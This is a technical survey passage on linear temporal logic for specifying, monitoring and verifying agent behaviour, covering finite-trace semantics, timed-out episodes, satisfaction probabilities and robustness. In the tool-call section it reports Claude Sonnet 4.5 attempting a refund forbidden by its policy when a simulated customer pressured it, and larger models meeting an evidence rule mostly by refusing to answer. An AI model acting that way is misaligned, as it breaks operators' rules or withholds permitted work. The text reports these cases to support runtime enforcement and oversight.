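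*Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) describes how an agent could both restore a condition m when it fails and act beforehand to prevent the failure. Once the goal to maintain m is active, the agent monitors m. If it believes m is false, it adopts a recovery goal, an achievement goal to make m true again. If it believes m is true but its look-ahead mechanism predicts that m will fail, it adopts a preventive goal. When m is true and no longer under threat, the agent goes back to monitoring. This continues until a separate success or failure condition ends the maintenance goal.

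Telang and colleagues object to representing maintenance as "always m" because that formula does not allow m to fail and be restored. An aircraft engine, for example, wears out and needs a mechanic from time to time. The objection applies to G m but not to G(¬m → F m), which allows m to fail any number of times if it is later restored. Neither formula represents how an agent monitors m or predicts its failure. A successful proactive agent and a reactive agent whose engine happens never to fail both produce runs that satisfy G m.

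An agent can also violate a goal's formula while following the rules for carrying out that goal. In Dastani and colleagues' system, an agent given the goal G φ while φ is false first adopts an achievement goal for φ and then maintains it. If both steps succeed, the run satisfies F G φ but not G φ, because φ was false at the start.

Outside interference can also make a condition impossible to maintain. A robot told to keep the space in front of it clear cannot succeed if someone keeps putting obstacles there. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, argue that even requiring such agents always to return to a good state is too strong. They call a set of states k-maintainable if the agent can always reach one of them within k steps when nothing interferes. Each new disturbance may move the agent to a different state, and it then starts its return from there.

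Their main example is a database that repairs itself after updates. If updates arrive without pause, the database may never become consistent, even though its repair rules are correct. If a repair takes at most k steps and each step takes at most t seconds, allowing no more than one update every k × t seconds leaves enough time for the repairs.

LTL can express the condition that an agent reaches b at least once in any k consecutive undisturbed moves, if the labels record interference. Let d be true at a step when an outside action causes the next change of state. For k = 2, the formula is G((¬d ∧ X ¬d) → X(b ∨ X b)), which means that two undisturbed moves in a row always bring the agent to b at least once. Without d, an observer cannot distinguish an agent that neglects b from one that never gets the chance to restore it.

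### Training a network to respect an invariant

A neural policy has no list of goals to which a programmer could add "maintain b". Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead put the formula into the training objective, using LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. They train two kinds of network, Decision Transformers and Trajectory Transformers, which learn from recorded episodes to predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The objective is

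L = α L_φ + (1 − α) L_D

L_D measures how badly the network predicts the recorded data. L_φ is −log P, where P is the estimated probability that a sequence generated by the network satisfies the formula φ. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

The test environment is a grid with walls, bombs and coloured goal cells. The two specifications are G ¬bomb and G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. Without the formula, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every episode, and values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At α = 0.6, the network trained on G ¬bomb satisfied its formula in every episode but never reached a goal. At α = 0.8, it avoided all bombs and reached a goal every time. Both of these policies satisfy G ¬bomb, so the formula does not distinguish the useful policy from the one that never reaches a goal.

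The weight of 0.6 produced the same behaviour under G ¬bomb ∧ F goal, where it counted as a failure. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Its satisfaction rate rose from 35% to 50% for G ¬bomb and from 1.8% to 4.7% for the conjunction. Ansarifard and colleagues report that in many episodes it avoided the bombs but ran out of time before reaching a goal.

### Rules over tool calls

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are programs that search, send email, book flights or change records. A run is a sequence of calls with their arguments and results, and a proposition can be "this call sends an email". Rules for these agents are mostly about the order of calls, so weak until is more useful than a plain invariant.

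"No sending before approval" is written (¬send) W approved. This formula allows any number of emails after one approval, so the rule should apply to each message m separately, as (¬send(m)) W approved(m). *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a conditional version: the user must confirm an email if it contains private information. With suitable propositions, this is G((send ∧ private) → confirmed).

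Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, translate company manuals into LTL. For a manual on business travel from x to y, they use rules of these forms:

- (¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y))) W checked(x, y): no booking before a check of the distance.
- G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y)): once a check finds the distance to be under 500 km, no flight on that route.
- F(train_ok(x, y) ∨ flight_ok(x, y)): some booking eventually succeeds.

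Each rule applies to one route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. An agent could satisfy both safety rules by checking the distance and stopping, which is why the manual's translation includes the F rule. *Soteria* (2026) similarly requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it.

Safety and liveness rules need different treatment while the agent is working. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks each proposed call against the run so far and can block it if it would definitely violate a rule. This works for a safety rule such as (¬send) W approved. The liveness rule G(search → F cite) requires every search to lead eventually to a citation. Because a citation may still come while the agent is working, *AgentLTL* checks such rules at the end of the run.

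Anand and colleagues' system also tells the agent which calls would make progress and prevents it from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, until it reaches a limit on the number of calls. On a set of airline tasks, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts from 34% to 61%. Agents in systems that offered less guidance did worse and often repeated blocked calls.

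Order is also what unaided models get wrong most often. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. The models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall order of calls, but at least 86% of those on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order.

Some rules are easy to satisfy vacuously. Elkoussy and Perez also required every file name, identifier or number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer complies because it mentions none of these. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, compliance rose, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals.

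*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines published collections of agent runs and concludes that the value of checking them depends as much on what the trace records as on the specification language. If the trace omits approvals, for instance, nobody can evaluate (¬send) W approved.

A rule can be enforced from outside the agent. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) block calls that would break rules such as "authenticate before accessing data". On customer-service tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% figures are for the model and the enforcement together, so only the runs without enforcement show how well the model follows the rules by itself.

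One of their tests also pushes the agent towards a violation. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A simulated customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the forbidden refund, although its instructions contained the policy. With enforcement, it refused and passed the case to a human. If every customer had asked for a refund to the original card, the log would have satisfied the refund rule with or without enforcement.

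## What the formulas mean when an episode ends

In the standard definition of LTL, a run never ends, so there is always a next step. Training episodes do end, so anyone who checks a formula against an episode has to decide what the formula means at the last step and what to conclude about later steps that never took place.

### LTL on finite runs

Researchers usually handle the last step with LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. For example, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), an audit of reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, uses LTLf because its episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give LTLf the same syntax as LTL. For a run with steps 0 to n, only the conditions for X and U change:

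- X φ is true at t when t < n and φ is true at t + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at t under the same condition as before, except that the step k at which ψ is true can be no later than n.

F and G keep their definitions in terms of U, so both now cover only the steps up to and including the last.

The formula X φ is false at the last step, whatever φ is. Even "X true" is false there, although it is true at every earlier step. The formula "¬X true" therefore holds only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last. Last is never true on an infinite run.

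This version of X is called "strong next" because it requires a next step to exist. "Weak next", written N here, means N φ = ¬X¬φ. It requires φ to hold at the next step if there is one, so N φ is always true at the last step. The two operators are equivalent on infinite runs, but on finite runs F needs X and G needs N. F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ, and G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ N G φ. If the condition for G used X instead, it could never hold at the last step, so no finite run would satisfy G φ.

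The choice between strong and weak next can change what a rule permits. G(docked → X ¬docked) requires the robot to leave the dock after one step. On a finite run it also forbids docking at the last step, whereas G(docked → N ¬docked) does not. Ansarifard and colleagues write X for strong next, but *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), which proposes a common syntax for software tools, uses X for weak next and X[!] for strong next. A formula copied from a paper into a tool can therefore mean something different.

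### Why patrolling needs a different formula

On finite runs, G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step. G F p requires F p to be true at every step, including the last, where F p is true only if p is. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, F p is true at every step, so G F p is true. F G p requires p to hold from some step through the last. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, G p is true there, so F G p is true of the run.

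The delivery robot's run satisfies F docked but violates G F docked, because the robot is not docked at step 5, the last step. G F delivered and F G delivered are both true, although the robot delivers only once and nothing in the run shows that it would deliver again. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that no direct nesting of F and G is meaningful on finite runs.

Formulas that nest F inside G through a conditional, such as G(low → F docked), usually remain meaningful. The restoring rule G(¬b → F b) is an exception. It is equivalent to G F b, so it requires only that b hold at the end of the episode.

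The patrolling formula G F blue ∧ G F green requires the robot to be in a blue region and a green region at the last step. If the regions do not overlap, no finite run satisfies it. Conditionals do not solve the problem, as De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) show in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* with this formula:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

An infinite run can satisfy the formula by alternating between a and b, but no finite run can satisfy it. A finite run that did would have a last step at which a or b holds. If a holds there, b must hold then or later. Since neither holds later, b must hold at the same step, which the final clause forbids. The same argument applies if b holds there. De Giacomo and colleagues also warn against a shortcut from the planning literature, which takes the Büchi automaton for infinite runs and accepts any finite run that ends in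 an accepting state. For this formula, the shortcut wrongly accepts some finite runs.

Designers can replace the patrolling formula in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to require a fixed number of visits. If the regions do not overlap, F(blue ∧ F(green ∧ F(blue ∧ F green))) requires the robot to visit blue and green alternately, twice each. However, a robot that completes these visits and then stands still satisfies the formula, and requiring more visits makes the formula longer.

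Another option is to limit the gap between visits. G(blue ∨ N(blue ∨ N blue)) forbids three consecutive steps outside blue, and a second formula can do the same for green. Weak next allows an exception at the end of the run, when there may be too few steps left for another visit. With strong next, the two formulas would require the robot to be in both blue and green at the last step, so together they would again be unsatisfiable. The designer has to choose the limit, and an episode too short to exceed it satisfies the formula even if the robot never visits blue.

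A designer can also keep the original formula and interpret it on infinite runs. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends LTLf to infinite runs because formulas over finite runs cannot express recurrence or persistence. But episodes then provide only partial evidence, such as Jackermeier and Abate's counts of completed cycles, and any claim about what the agent does forever is an extrapolation.

### Success, failure and time-out

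An episode can end because the agent succeeded, failed, or ran out of time. In one gridworld from *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026), the episode ends when a sliding agent stops on the goal. In another, it ends when the agent steps into lava. Both also limit the number of steps.

*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, groups success and failure as "termination", which depends on the state the agent has reached. A time-out is "truncation", in which the experimenter stops an episode that could have continued. In theoretical models, termination usually means entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward.

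The difference matters during training because many algorithms estimate how much reward would follow the final step. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for such calculations, uses zero after termination and an estimated value after truncation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that this distinction is important for learning policies that still perform well past the time limit. LTLf evaluates every finite run as if it were complete, so it does not distinguish between the two cases.

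Judging a formula only on the steps before the episode ended is reasonable when the episode ended in success or failure. A car that has hit a wall will not park later in that episode, so F parked stays false. A car that has parked can no longer hit the wall, so G ¬collision stays true. After a time-out, however, F delivered is false even if the robot was one step from its destination, and G ¬hazard is true even if the robot was one step from a danger zone.

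When a and b are propositional, extra steps can change F a from false to true and G b from true to false, but never the reverse. Counting timed-out runs as complete in effect requires a to hold by the time limit for F a to be true. Any resulting error will therefore underestimate how often the policy would achieve a with more time, or overestimate how often it would maintain b.

### Verdicts on a timed-out run

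Suppose a time limit stops the delivery robot after step 4, one step before it would have delivered the parcel. As before, the battery is low at steps 1 and 2 and the robot docks at step 3.

Hardware engineers face the same problem when a simulation stops before the circuit has finished responding. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) defines three views of such a run. LTLf takes the neutral view. In the weak view, a formula holds if the run has not yet violated it, and in the strong view it holds only if the run already contains all the evidence needed to establish it. Formally, the definitions treat whatever follows the last step as an empty run, on which every formula holds weakly and none holds strongly. Negation swaps the two views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly. Both F delivered and ¬F delivered therefore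 hold weakly on the timed-out run.

Researchers in runtime verification, who check systems as they run, add truth values beyond "true" and "false". *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) compares two such logics. In LTL3, a formula is true of a finite run if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and otherwise inconclusive. RV-LTL divides the inconclusive cases into "possibly true" and "possibly false", according to the verdict under finite-run semantics. Their longer report, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), argues that two truth values can never be enough. After the first step of a run, X p could still turn out either way, so both "true" and "false" would be premature.

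Planning researchers often turn a finite run into an infinite one by repeating its final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for properties of programs. In *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, Bauer and Haslum (2010) trace the practice in planning to Bacchus and Kabanza. Repeating the final state fits the classical planning assumption that only the plan's actions change the world.

The table applies each approach to the timed-out run. X is strong next in the finite-run columns.

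| Formula | LTLf (neutral) | Weak view | Strong view | LTL3 | RV-LTL | Final state repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F docked | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| G ¬low | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| F delivered | false | true | false | inconclusive | possibly false | false |
| G ¬hazard | true | true | false | inconclusive | possibly true | true |
| G(low → F docked) | true | true | false | inconclusive | possibly true | true |
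| G F docked | false | true | false | inconclusive | possibly false | false |
| G(docked → X X ¬low) | false | true | false | inconclusive | possibly false | true |

All six verdicts agree on F docked and G ¬low, because the run settled both before time ran out. LTLf makes F delivered false, just as it would if the robot had broken down. RV-LTL distinguishes G ¬low, which no continuation can make true, from F delivered, which the next step would have made true.

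G(low → F docked) is inconclusive in LTL3 on every finite run, since the robot might dock after every future low battery or might let the battery run low and never dock again. RV-LTL is more useful here because it gives "possibly false" while the robot has yet to dock after a low battery, and "possibly true" otherwise. "Possibly false" doesn't measure how likely failure is, so a robot one step from its destination and a robot stuck in a corner both receive that verdict on F delivered.

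Repeating the final state does not solve the time-out problem either. Bauer and Haslum prove that this method agrees with LTLf on every formula without a next operator. In the table, the two differ only in the last row, which requires the battery not to be low two steps after docking. The requirement fails in LTLf because step 5 does not exist. It holds if the final state repeats, because the battery is still not low at step 5. Repeating the final state also preserves every equivalence of ordinary LTL, including the one between ¬X φ and X ¬φ.

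LTL3 and RV-LTL have the opposite weakness, because they treat an episode that really has ended as if it could continue. After a crash, F parked is inconclusive in LTL3, because the definition allows every continuation of the labels, including those in which the wrecked car drives into its bay. Repeating the final state gives the right answer because it treats the crash as an absorbing state. A sensible practice is therefore to use LTLf or repetition for runs that end in success or failure, and RV-LTL for runs that time out.

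Ansarifard and colleagues use a stricter rule for the sequences their networks generate. They count a sequence without an end marker as incomplete, and therefore as violating the formula. So an unfinished sequence fails G ¬bomb even if it contains no bomb, and fails F goal even if the agent has already reached the goal.

### Formulas that keep their meaning on infinite runs

Many software tools for LTL accept only infinite runs, so researchers often need to extend an episode before checking it. Repeating the final state works well for propositions that describe a state, such as "the car is in its bay", but is less natural for propositions that describe actions. If an assistant's last action is to send an email, it sends emails forever in the extended run.

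De Giacomo and colleagues study a different extension, which adds infinitely many steps where a new proposition, *end*, is true and all other propositions are false. They call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if it is true of a finite run exactly when it is true of the extended run. F docked is insensitive because *docked* is false at every added step. Negations and conjunctions of insensitive formulas are also insensitive, so G ¬hazard, which is equivalent to ¬F hazard, is too.

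G charged changes meaning when the run is extended. A finite run in which the battery is charged at every step satisfies the formula, but the extended run violates it as soon as *end* begins. The same maintained condition would keep its meaning if it were written as G ¬low, with *low* as the opposite of *charged*. An achievement goal, however, changes meaning when it is written with the negation. F ¬low is true of every extended run, even if the battery was low throughout the episode. G F docked also changes meaning, since it is false of every extended run.

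De Giacomo and colleagues checked the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and found that all but one are insensitive. The insensitive patterns include G(a → F b) and (¬b) W a, which are also common in rules about agents. The exception is G(a ≡ X ¬b), which is meant to stop b from coming directly after a. On a finite run, it also stops a from occurring last. Replacing X with weak next removes this side effect.

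A general translation handles formulas that do change meaning. It replaces F φ with F(φ ∧ ¬end) and G φ with G(φ ∨ end), and treats the other temporal operators similarly. An ordinary LTL tool can then check any LTLf formula correctly. To test whether a formula is insensitive, we can use the tool to check whether the original and translated formulas are equivalent on all runs of the extended form.

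### Stating the horizon

An explanation of an episodic agent should give the time limit along with the formula, because the same behaviour can satisfy a formula much less often in longer episodes. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of entering a danger zone at each step, independently of earlier steps. It satisfies G ¬hazard in about 90% of 100-step episodes, but in only about 37% of 1,000-step episodes. On an infinite run, it would enter a danger zone with probability 1. The explanation should therefore say "avoids danger for 100 steps in about 90% of episodes" instead of "always avoids danger".

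The explanation should also report how episodes ended. If a robot satisfies F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard in 170 of 200 episodes, the other 30 might all have ended in a danger zone or all have timed out safely on the way to the destination. The success rate is 85% in both cases, but a longer time limit might raise it only in the second. For the timed-out runs, separate RV-LTL verdicts on F delivered and G ¬hazard would show which part of the formula was still undecided. Readers who want to reproduce the result also need to know whether "next" is strong or weak and, if the researchers extended the runs, what they assumed about the added steps.

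Finally, the explanation should specify whether the policy receives the remaining time as an input. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* trains such a policy in a gridworld with two goals, and the policy learns to stay in place when too little time remains to reach either. In an episode that starts with too little time, F goal is false because the agent does not try to reach a goal. Extending the time limit changes such a policy's behaviour from the first step, so a longer test would not show how the original episodes would have continued.

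## When a formula is true of a policy rather than of one run

Some of a policy's runs may satisfy a formula while others violate it. The statement "the policy satisfies φ" can therefore mean at least four things:

- Every run that the policy can produce satisfies φ.
- The policy's runs satisfy φ with probability one.
- They satisfy φ with probability at least p, for some chosen threshold p.
- They satisfy φ with a higher probability than the runs of rival policies.

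The last three readings rely on the satisfaction probability, which Yang and colleagues define as the probability that a run of the policy in a given environment makes φ true. It depends on the environment as well as the policy, so an icy floor can lower it even if the network doesn't change. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) use a version of the fourth reading, calling a policy "probability-optimal" if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability.

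The table applies the four readings to *F delivered* for three robots, each with one rival and no time limit.

| Robot and rival | Probability | Every run | Probability one | At least 0.95 | More often than rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a stuck door that opens on half of all pushes; the rival always arrives | 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Takes a lift that breaks down for good in 4% of runs; the rival always arrives | 0.96 | no | no | yes | no |
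| Crosses an icy yard and arrives in 30% of runs; the rival arrives in 10% | 0.3 | no | no | no | yes |

The stuck door could stay shut forever, and that run violates the formula. But the probability that the door is still shut after n pushes is 0.5ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the run in which it never opens has probability zero. If an episode has only finitely many possible runs, the first two readings are equivalent, because each possible run has a positive probability.

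Some rules that hold for runs fail for policies. Every run satisfies either φ or ¬φ, but the robot in the icy yard satisfies neither *F delivered* nor its negation with probability one. The probabilities of two formulas also don't determine the probability of their conjunction. If a robot satisfies *F delivered* in 90% of runs and *G ¬hazard* in 90%, it satisfies both in between 80% and 90% of runs. An explanation of the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint) should therefore give the probability of the whole formula.

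### From a formula to a probability

To compute the satisfaction probability of F a ∧ G ¬b, we first translate the formula into an automaton. Each state of the automaton represents what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Three states are enough:

- In *waiting*, the rest of the run must satisfy F a ∧ G ¬b. A label with b leads to *trap*, a label with a but not b leads to *success*, and a label with neither leaves the automaton in *waiting*.
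- In *success*, a has already occurred and only G ¬b remains. A label with b leads to *trap*, and any other label leaves the automaton in *success*.
- In *trap*, b has occurred and nothing can repair the run, so the automaton stays there.

A finite run satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in *success*, and an infinite run satisfies it if the automaton reaches *success* and stays there. If a robot delivers its parcel and then drives into a danger zone, the automaton moves from *success* to *trap*, unless the episode ends on delivery.

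Next, we pair the automaton with the environment. A state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. The policy chooses an action, the environment moves to s′, and the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves to q′. The probability of this step is the sum of π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) over all actions a. A step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) has probability zero if the automaton's rules do not take q to q′ on the label of s′.

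Suppose a robot is in a hall. At each step it reaches its destination with probability 0.2, enters a danger zone with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays in the hall. After delivering, it stays safely at the destination. Let x be the probability of satisfying F delivered ∧ G ¬hazard from the hall in *waiting*. The probability is 1 at the destination and 0 in the danger zone, so

x = 0.75x + 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 0

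and x = 0.8. With a limit of ten moves, the probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.755. If the robot instead returned to the hall after each delivery and worked forever, it would eventually enter the danger zone with probability one, and x would be 0.

Longer formulas can need many more automaton states, but the principle is the same. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that, with probability one, a run of a finite system ends in a set of states that it never leaves, and keeps visiting every state in that set. In the product, each such set either satisfies or violates the formula, so the probability that a run satisfies the formula is the probability that it reaches a satisfying set.

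For a neural policy in a complex simulator, the product is usually too large for exact calculation. Researchers can instead run the policy many times and count the episodes that satisfy the formula. A standard bound, which Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) apply in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, gives the number of runs C that is enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

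C ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, 738 episodes give an error of at most five percentage points, and 18,445 give at most one. The required number of episodes does not grow with the number of states. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, where the required sample does not grow with the size of the population.

### Formulas that require memory

The formula F(a ∧ F b) requires the agent to reach a and then b. Suppose three cells lie in a row, with a on the left and b on the right. The agent starts in the middle, and from either end it can only return there. To satisfy the formula, it has to go left on one visit to the middle and right on a later one. A policy based only on the current cell cannot distinguish the two visits. If it always goes left, it never reaches b, and if it always goes right, it never reaches a.

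Choosing at random helps, but not as much as memory. If the agent goes left with probability q, it completes the task in three moves with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. An agent with memory does so every time. If there is no time limit but the episode ends at b, the random policy succeeds with probability q for any q below 1, since it only has to go left first. At q = 1 it never reaches b, so the probability drops to 0. No policy of this kind is therefore optimal, because for any q below 1, a slightly higher q does better.

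The automaton can supply the missing memory. Its state records whether a has occurred, so a policy that receives both the cell and the automaton's state can go left before a occurs and go right after it. Perez and colleagues describe how to turn a policy for the product into one for the original environment that uses the automaton as its memory.

Someone who only wants to check a trained policy can run the automaton alongside it without giving the policy the automaton's state as input. A low satisfaction probability for an ordered task may then mean that the policy cannot remember what it has done, rather than that training favoured a different order.

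### How small risks defeat "always"

An agent that again has an independent 0.1% risk at each step, here of entering b, satisfies G ¬b over n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ. The table compares this with the probability of satisfying F a for an agent that has the same 0.1% chance of reaching a at each step.

| Steps | G ¬b | F a |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

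With a threshold of 0.9, the same agent satisfies G ¬b in episodes of up to 105 steps and fails in longer ones. To satisfy the formula with probability 0.99 over 10,000 steps, it could slip only about once in a million steps. The slip rate describes this agent better than the formula does, because it doesn't change with the length of the episode. Real agents may slip mainly in certain places, such as near stairs, and a single rate would not show where.

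On an endless run, any constant slip rate above zero makes a violation certain, so an agent that slips once in a million steps gets the same score as one that slips on every second step. Perez and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must stay in its starting state forever. One action keeps it there for certain, and another lets it leave with a small probability p. Always choosing the first action gives a satisfaction probability of 1, while always choosing the second gives 0 for any p above zero. Discounted rewards change much less. If the agent earns 1 for each step in the starting state and γ = 0.99, its expected discounted total is 100 with the first action and about 99.9 with the second when p = 0.00001.

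### What finite samples can guarantee

This sensitivity limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. Yang and colleagues study a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). After N sampled transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. This must hold in every environment, for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, and N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

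They prove that reinforcement learning can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, two steps are enough for a ∧ X a, but no fixed number of steps is enough for F a or G b.

The proof uses two environments that an algorithm cannot easily tell apart. Both have a starting state g, two states h and q that the agent cannot leave, and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. In the second, the two actions swap roles. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. For the formula F h, the argument has four steps:

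1. In each environment, always choosing the right action reaches h with probability one.
2. Whichever action finally takes the agent out of g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1. For ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
3. The two environments produce the same data until the algorithm observes an exit from g. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
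4. Without an exit, the algorithm can do no better than a coin toss in both environments. In at least one of them, it therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 1,609 samples if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Both cases have the same numbers of states and actions, so no sample size computed from those numbers alone is always enough.

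Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by labelling similar environments so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h. For a finitary formula, they reduce the problem to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. They also tested several existing algorithms for LTL objectives and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

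The theorem does not rule out learning in the long run. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related impossibility result for safety properties but leaves open whether any algorithm converges to the best policy for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 paper by Le and colleagues with the first such algorithm and presents another approach. Its algorithm works in stages, guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Once the guess is low enough, each stage has a PAC guarantee, and with probability one the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies. The stage at which this happens depends on unknown features of the environment, so a user can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

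The theorem is about finding a good policy, whereas an explanation describes a policy that is already fixed. If episodes have a time limit, we know by the end of each episode whether any given formula is true, including *F a* and *G b*. The bound on sample size from the opinion-poll comparison then applies, even if the environment's probabilities are unknown. Researchers can therefore still measure how often a trained robot satisfies *G ¬hazard* in 100-step episodes, despite the theorem.

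Claims about endless runs are hard to check even for a fixed policy. In an example from Daca and colleagues, a run moves back and forth between two states, t and u, without reaching the goal. If there is a rare exit to the goal that nobody has observed, the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1 instead of 0.5. But if every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without an exit give 99% confidence that there is none.

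Extrapolating to longer episodes is also risky. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 episodes of 100 steps without entering a danger zone. At 95% confidence, its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3% per episode. If the risk is the same at every step, the robot could violate *G ¬hazard* in up to about 26% of 10,000-step runs.

### How far a run is from violation

A satisfaction probability counts a narrow escape and a comfortable success equally. Robustness measures the difference. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, define it for a version of LTL on finite runs whose propositions compare a quantity with a threshold:

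- The robustness of f(s) < c is c − f(s), the distance from the threshold.
- The robustness of ¬φ is minus that of φ.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" the maximum.
- G takes the minimum over all steps, and F the maximum.

A run with a positive value satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative value violates it. Suppose a delivery counts as made when the robot is within 0.5 metres of its destination, and the robot has to stay more than 1 metre from a danger zone. The table shows one run, with distances in metres.

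| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to destination | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Margin for *delivered* | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Distance to danger zone | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Margin for *¬hazard* | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

*F delivered* has a robustness of 0.3, the best margin in its row, and *G ¬hazard* has 0.2, the worst in its row. The conjunction takes the smaller value, 0.2, so step 2 alone determines the result. A robot that stayed 1.2 metres from the danger zone at every step would receive the same score, although it would be close to danger throughout. A more precise delivery would not change the score either.

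The robustness of an F ("eventually") formula is the largest margin at any step. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) gives an example in which a quantity has to lie between 5 and 10 at some point, and the margins are −1, 1 and 2. The robustness is 2, and it would still be 2 if the first two margins were far below zero.

Robustness also depends on the choice of units. If designers measured the distance to the danger zone in centimetres, *G ¬hazard* would have a robustness of 20, and the conjunction would have a robustness of 0.3, the value for the delivery. Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained on robustness may put all its effort into one part of the task if the parts have different scales, and they adjusted the scales by hand. A yes-or-no proposition, such as whether an opponent has been defeated, has no natural margin.

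In one experiment, a robot arm had to put bread into a toaster without hitting the table or the toaster. It also had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and then open it. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

A policy can have high average robustness without a high probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose policy A satisfies a formula with a margin of 10 in 90% of runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest. Policy B always satisfies it with a margin of 1. The average robustness is 8.99 for A and 1 for B, so training on robustness favours A even though only B always succeeds. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and gives a lower bound. If violating runs never have positive robustness, the satisfaction probability is at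 least the average robustness divided by the highest possible robustness. If the highest possible robustness is 10, the bound is 0.899 for A, close to the true 0.9, but only 0.1 for B, whose true probability is 1.

### Quantitative reward monitors

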